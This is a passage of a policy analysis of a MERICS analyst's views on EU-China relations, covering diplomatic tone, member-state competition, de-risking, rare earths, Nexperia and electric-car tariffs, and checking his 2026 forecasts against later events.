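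Mayer and Godehardt want the EU to defend its interests firmly in private and be more constructive in public, according to CASSIS's *Prof. Dr. Maximilan Mayer and Dr. Nadine Godehardt on EU-China relations* (2026), a University of Bonn summary. They also suggest exploring a new framework for negotiating a free trade agreement.

Like them, Stec wants regular talks at the highest level and a long-term strategy, and he thinks that public language affects what governments can achieve. He disagrees with them about what the public should hear. He argues that if European leaders are friendly in public and raise the hard issues only in private, other governments and voters will mostly see the friendliness. Beijing's readouts will then look accurate even when they leave out the hard issues.

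The evidence does not settle whether a softer tone works with Beijing. Trump's visit is a weak model for the EU, because Beijing may have responded more to American power than to tone. The EU tried a softer tone in early 2025. Beijing lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament but, as Stec told the podcast, did not engage with the EU's more substantive demands. This counts against relying on tone, but it was not a clean test, because in the same period the EU used a new procurement instrument against China and Beijing retaliated against European medical devices.

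A leader can be polite in public and still name the main disputes in a readout. That would meet most of Stec's requests and at least part of what Godehardt and Mayer want, though it would fall short of their positive vision. Beijing might still take offence.

### Conditions while governments compete

The bigger difficulty for the playbook is that European governments compete for the same Chinese money and market access. A country that insists on benchmarks and suspension clauses risks losing Chinese investment to a less demanding neighbour, while the rest of the EU shares the benefit of its firmness. In the two months before February 2026, the leaders of France, Ireland, Finland and Britain went to Beijing, largely to seek better access to the Chinese market, according to Euronews (2026).

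Merz followed later that month, and his visit was only partly in line with such advice. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) reported that he spoke openly about Chinese overcapacity and announced regular consultations between the two governments from 2027. But OSW (2026) found his tone notably conciliatory and criticised him for avoiding the subject of Indo-Pacific security. Table.Media's *EU-China relations* (2026) added that he had coordinated mainly with France and Britain, and that the EU had played little part.

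Beijing does not seem keen on conditions either. In Stec's July 2025 forum, Jin Ling of the Foreign Ministry's China Institute of International Studies objected to "setting preconditions for pragmatic cooperation". Yan Shaohua of Fudan University was more open to a bargain, suggesting a deal on electric cars first and then agreements for other sectors, "grounded in reciprocity and transparency". Such narrow agreements would suit Stec's benchmarks better than another broad memorandum.

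The 2025 update of the audit describes an "engagement competition" in which member states want to keep their options open and are less willing to risk retaliation because of their interest in Chinese factories and food exports. On the podcast, Stec warned that Beijing could play governments off against each other, and said they should not sacrifice European unity or their commitment to de-risking in exchange for investment. When the host suggested that Europe was finally getting organised, he called this "an optimistic assessment" and said that many of the EU's plans still needed support from the member states.

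He has no full answer to how one government can hold out for conditions when its neighbours do not. The audit update comes closest, proposing to change the incentives at EU level. Governments ready to act could form groups that others join later, more of the rules could become binding EU law, and access to some EU funds could depend on specific measures against risk. This makes more sense than asking each government to hold out alone. But member states would have to agree to much of it, including those that currently gain from being less demanding than their neighbours.

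## What has he said about de-risking, technology and AI?

Stec supports de-risking but wants governments to decide how much of it they can afford. He discusses technology mostly in terms of trade and dependence, for example who supplies Europe with rare earths and on what terms Chinese carmakers build factories there. He has said very little about AI.

### What Beijing wants from Europe

On the MERICS podcast in January 2026, Stec said China's aims in Europe had not fundamentally changed. He said Beijing wants to keep Europe out of any effort to contain China and to stop the EU from restricting access to its technology and market too much. Beijing wants Europe to remain, as he put it, a "good, big, quiet, open market for China".

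The European market matters to China because Chinese factories make more than Chinese customers buy. In an October 2025 article for MERICS's regular briefing, *Europe China 360°*, Stec and Jacob Gunter examined where Chinese carmakers could sell their surplus. The carmakers have little prospect of selling in the United States, buyers in Japan and South Korea overwhelmingly prefer local brands, and Russia and India have raised barriers. Poorer countries can take many of the cars, but Europe has a large middle class, and the cars earn higher margins there. Gunter and Stec therefore expected China to fight hard for access to the EU.

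Europe's dependence on Chinese supplies gives Beijing leverage in that fight. One of Stec's examples is rare earths, metals used in magnets, electric cars and weapons. China processes about 90 percent of the world's supply and tightened its export licensing in 2025. According to Gunter and Stec, Beijing limited exports before that July's EU-China summit to win concessions on EU tariffs on electric cars. The summit produced an alert system for supply disruptions, but the system did not help much at first. An unsigned item in the same MERICS briefing reported that by mid-September China had approved less than a quarter of the more than 140 licence applications that the EU Chamber of Commerce in China was monitoring.

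In October China extended the controls to more elements and to refining technology. In MERICS's *How can the EU navigate China’s rare earths export controls*, Stec then asked six experts how the EU should respond, but did not give his own answer. Jens Eskelund, the president of the EU Chamber, recommended negotiating general licences that would cover repeated shipments for about three years. Alicia García Herrero of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, warned that the faster the EU gave in, the faster China would ask for more. Francesca Ghiretti of RAND Europe explained that export controls are such a strong weapon because a factory that runs out of a key input stops at once, while a tariff takes time to hurt.

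His other example is Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. Arcesati (2026) describes the dispute over the company in *EU*, a chapter on Europe's technology relations with China. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used emergency powers to take control of Nexperia, over allegations that its chief executive had improperly transferred assets. Beijing responded by blocking shipments of finished chips from Nexperia's plants in China. The company sent 70 to 80 percent of its wafers there for processing, testing and packaging, so European carmakers soon had to cut or suspend production.

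In his playbook for dealing with Beijing, Stec says the threat to the car industry came from the Dutch decision and leaves out China's block on chip exports. That block makes Nexperia a good example of exposure, because Beijing could stop European assembly lines by withholding simple chips that few people had considered important.

### Greenland and the price of a new opening

In January 2026, Chinese experts asked whether Trump's ambitions to acquire Greenland might move Europe closer to China. Stec analysed their articles and interviews in MERICS's *Europe China 360°* on 29 January.

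Their argument starts from the view that the United States pursues "predatory hegemony" and routinely presses Europe to do its bidding, including on China. They seemed partly surprised that the EU was ready to stand up to Trump and perhaps use its Anti-Coercion Instrument against him. Many still thought Europe could not go far in opposing him because it depended too much on the United States for its security, technology and economy. Zhang Jian of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, wrote that the EU "dares not to speak up".

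He Zhigao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued that Europe should know by now that it gains nothing from sacrificing its interests in China to please Trump, and that it has little to lose by turning to Beijing if American pressure continues anyway. Cui Hongjian of Beijing Foreign Studies University proposed that Europe and China work together on the green transition and resist American "resource imperialism". Several experts pointed to Canada and South Korea, which had just revived their economic ties with China.

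Most of the experts implied that Europe would have to loosen or abandon de-risking in return. They tended to call the policy illogical, arguing that if European companies have to replace cheap Chinese products in their supply chains, their costs rise, they become less competitive, and the green and digital transitions slow down. The Global Times, a nationalist Chinese newspaper, wrote that de-risking had become "de-development" and that Brussels was tightening it under American pressure.

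Stec replied that Chinese experts overlook that de-risking follows from the EU's own assessment of China. He said many of the EU's concerns are structural, such as the clash between an economy based on competition and one guided by the state. In his view, the experts also underestimate how seriously Europeans take the threat from Russia, and some even urged the EU to normalise relations with Moscow.

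He still advised European officials to study these texts as a rough guide to how Beijing would bargain. If Beijing thinks Europe is desperate for investment, it will probably offer friendlier words but few real concessions. It may also offer investment in exchange for lifting security restrictions, which Stec thinks the EU should refuse. He supports limited cooperation where interests align. During Trump's first term, for instance, the EU and China worked together to keep the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal going after the United States left them. But he does not expect such cooperation to settle the disputes over economic models.

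The experts have a point about American pressure. Arcesati notes that Washington used to help Europeans carry out important de-risking policies, sometimes by pressing them to treat Chinese technology as a threat. But she expects most governments to keep their assessment of China even though Trump has made de-risking more costly and complicated. This supports Stec, because a policy that came only from Washington should weaken when Europe falls out with it.

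Chinese opinion of the EU may also be changing. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *China Starts to Take the EU Seriously* (2026) draws on a study of almost 400 Chinese authors. It finds that since late 2025 a growing number have treated the EU's hard line as Europe's own position, though many still think Europe is following Washington.

Stec's January reply does not address the argument about costs. He returned to it in July in MERICS's *Europe China 360°* (2026), after reading more than 30 Chinese texts on Europe's complaints about Chinese exports. These texts blamed Europe's industrial troubles on high energy costs, weak innovation and companies moving production abroad. They said trade restrictions would raise costs for European firms that need Chinese parts.

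He agreed that Europe has problems of its own and that cheap Chinese inputs help some of its companies. But Chinese exporters increasingly sell more advanced products that compete directly with European ones. Many of the authors also objected that the EU's figures leave out services, where the EU has a surplus with China. Stec pointed out that this surplus was 21.3 billion euros in 2025, against a deficit of 360.6 billion in goods. He wants the EU to restrict imports while it invests in its own industry, so that the investment has time to work. This is a reasonable answer, but he does not estimate what de-risking would cost, so readers cannot judge whether it is worthwhile.

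### Conditions for Chinese investment

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Macron said Europe needed more Chinese investment in key sectors, as long as it contributed to growth and transferred some technology. On the podcast, Stec called such conditions crucial. In his view, besides creating jobs, a Chinese factory should transfer technology or strengthen European industry as part of a bigger plan.

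The car industry shows how difficult this is. In 2024 the EU imposed tariffs of 17 to 35.3 percent on electric cars from China, on top of its normal 10 percent duty. A year later, Gunter and Stec found mixed results. The tariffs offset specific subsidies, but Chinese brands still doubled their share of the EU market, partly by quadrupling exports of plug-in hybrids, which the tariffs do not cover. Some Chinese carmakers announced projects in Europe, such as a research centre in Spain and licensed production in Austria. Gunter and Stec could not tell how much the tariffs influenced these plans, because Beijing had told carmakers to pause investment in countries that supported the tariffs.

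Their article lists three approaches the EU was exploring:

- The EU could negotiate minimum prices or quotas, including voluntary Chinese limits on exports.
- It could use subsidies and public procurement to favour local content, joint ventures and technology transfer.
- It could restrict Chinese cars on security and data grounds, either by banning them or by requiring local suppliers for sensitive hardware and software.

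They expected a mix of the three, and called restrictions on security grounds the most politically contentious.

Technology transfer also needs Beijing's consent. Gunter and Stec noted that China was preparing export licences for its most advanced car technologies, including batteries. Arcesati calls transfer "easier said than done" and adds that each member state negotiates its own deals for new factories, which could start a race to the bottom. On the podcast, Stec warned about the rivalry between capitals but did not mention China's controls on technology. Those controls make his condition much harder to meet, because Beijing can refuse to license the technology Europe most wants.

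He also called for "right-sizing" de-risking, arguing that the EU has started so many initiatives at once that it has to make sure it spends its resources well. This is sensible, but he did not name a dependency that Europe should accept or a measure that could wait. A government that dislikes de-risking could easily use the same word to argue for less of it.

By July he was more concerned about speed, writing that the EU had "no time to waste" debating whether to confront China's economic distortions. He listed measures under discussion, including "Buy European" rules in the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, a list of high-risk suppliers under a revised Cybersecurity Act, and limits on dependence on a single supplier. Another proposal would spread the costs of Chinese retaliation across the member states, making it easier for an exposed country to support a firm line. Stec thought that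 together these measures could change EU-China economic relations if governments were ambitious enough.

### What he has said about AI

Stec has mentioned AI only in passing. In both the playbook and the podcast, he lists AI regulation among the global problems that Europe has to keep discussing with China. He added on the podcast that the two sides disagree on a number of these problems. The playbook also lists a May 2024 French-Chinese statement on AI governance, "based on the principle of AI for the common good", as an example of cooperation. Stec does not discuss what the statement achieved.

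He does not appear to have published a developed view on AI safety, the EU AI Act or Chinese AI models. His July analysis mentions the Cybersecurity Act in a single line. Unsigned items in the MERICS briefings have covered Huawei's chips and plans to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment from critical infrastructure. The Resilience Audit, which he helped to create, tracks Huawei's role in mobile networks. MERICS's *Profiling European countries' resilience towards China* (2026) puts the company's share of Czechia's 5G infrastructure at about 67 percent in 2024, the highest among the eleven countries.

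Colleagues do MERICS's detailed work on Chinese technology, among them Rebecca Arcesati, whom MERICS lists as its expert on technology, digital policy and AI.

### Three forecasts for 2026

At the end of the January podcast, Stec made three predictions for the year. He expected Washington and Beijing to keep pressuring the EU. He thought the EU would spend much of the year putting de-risking into practice and right-sizing it. He also expected Beijing to try to buy the support of individual countries without offering Europe a grand bargain.

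Pressure from China and the United States continued, as Stec had predicted, though this was an easy prediction because the pressure had already begun when he made it. In June, Ng reported in *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* (2026) that a social media account linked to Chinese state television had threatened to let economic ties deteriorate "even to the point of a freeze". In July, China placed 14 European entities under export controls for goods with military uses, according to CHOICE's *The EU's Chinese October* (2026). Ng also quoted Wang Yiwei of Renmin University, who said that Trump's tariffs and technology restrictions were pushing the EU to align with Washington.

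His forecast about de-risking was only partly right. The Commission proposed the revised Cybersecurity Act in January and the Industrial Accelerator Act in March, but in July Stec was still writing about what they could do if the EU adopted ambitious versions. Some trade measures took effect that summer. MERICS's *China’s export surge + Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law + Sino-German trade* mentions a 3-euro duty on small parcels and a 50 percent tariff on steel imports above a quota. These protect European producers and shops from cheap imports but do little to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies.

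On 5 October Merz and Macron asked the Commission to go further. OSW's *Niemiecki zwrot w polityce wobec Chin* (2026) reported that they wanted it to use its existing trade defences more widely, including for whole sectors. They also proposed a new power to restrict or completely cut off a trading partner's access to the single market. According to CHOICE, only a qualified majority of member states could block such a measure, so a few governments with close ties to Beijing could not stop it. The letter does not name China, but its complaints about subsidies and dumping closely match the EU's complaints about Beijing. With so many new proposals, there was little sign of the right-sizing Stec had predicted.

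Beijing did court individual countries. According to OSW, China said during Merz's visit in February that it planned to order up to 120 Airbus aircraft, and the two sides signed several other agreements. In April, MERICS's *EU Industrial Accelerator Act + Critical materials + Platform exports* (2026) noted that China's diplomacy in Europe had so far focused on member states. In late June, Germany and China agreed to relaunch a joint economic committee. In December, Perzyński's *Donald Tusk leci do Chin* (2026) reported on the Polish prime minister's trip to China.

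But Beijing also negotiated with the EU as a whole, which Stec had not predicted. On 29 June the two sides set up a trade and investment consultation mechanism, with working groups on trade imbalances, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization. Ng reported that it came with their first joint statement since 2019. In his July analysis, Stec listed the mechanism among Beijing's responses to the EU's plans, alongside critical letters and lobbying in national capitals. He thought Beijing was unlikely to offer meaningful solutions without enough pressure.

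On 9 October the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, announced that China had agreed to moderate its exports of hybrid cars. The agreement appears to work as a quota, one of the options Gunter and Stec had described a year earlier. It is far from a grand bargain, given the size of the EU's trade deficit with China, but it is a real concession, which China made to the EU as a whole rather than to one member state.

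The timing supports Stec's argument about pressure. The Commission was reportedly already preparing tariffs on Chinese plug-in hybrids in the summer, and the French-German letter arrived four days before the deal. Internationale Politik Quarterly also concludes that a tougher line works, but acknowledges that Beijing may have made a minor concession to gain time just before EU leaders met on 15 and 16 October. That would fit Stec's warning that China uses talks to delay measures it dislikes. He appears not to have commented publicly on the agreement or the letter.
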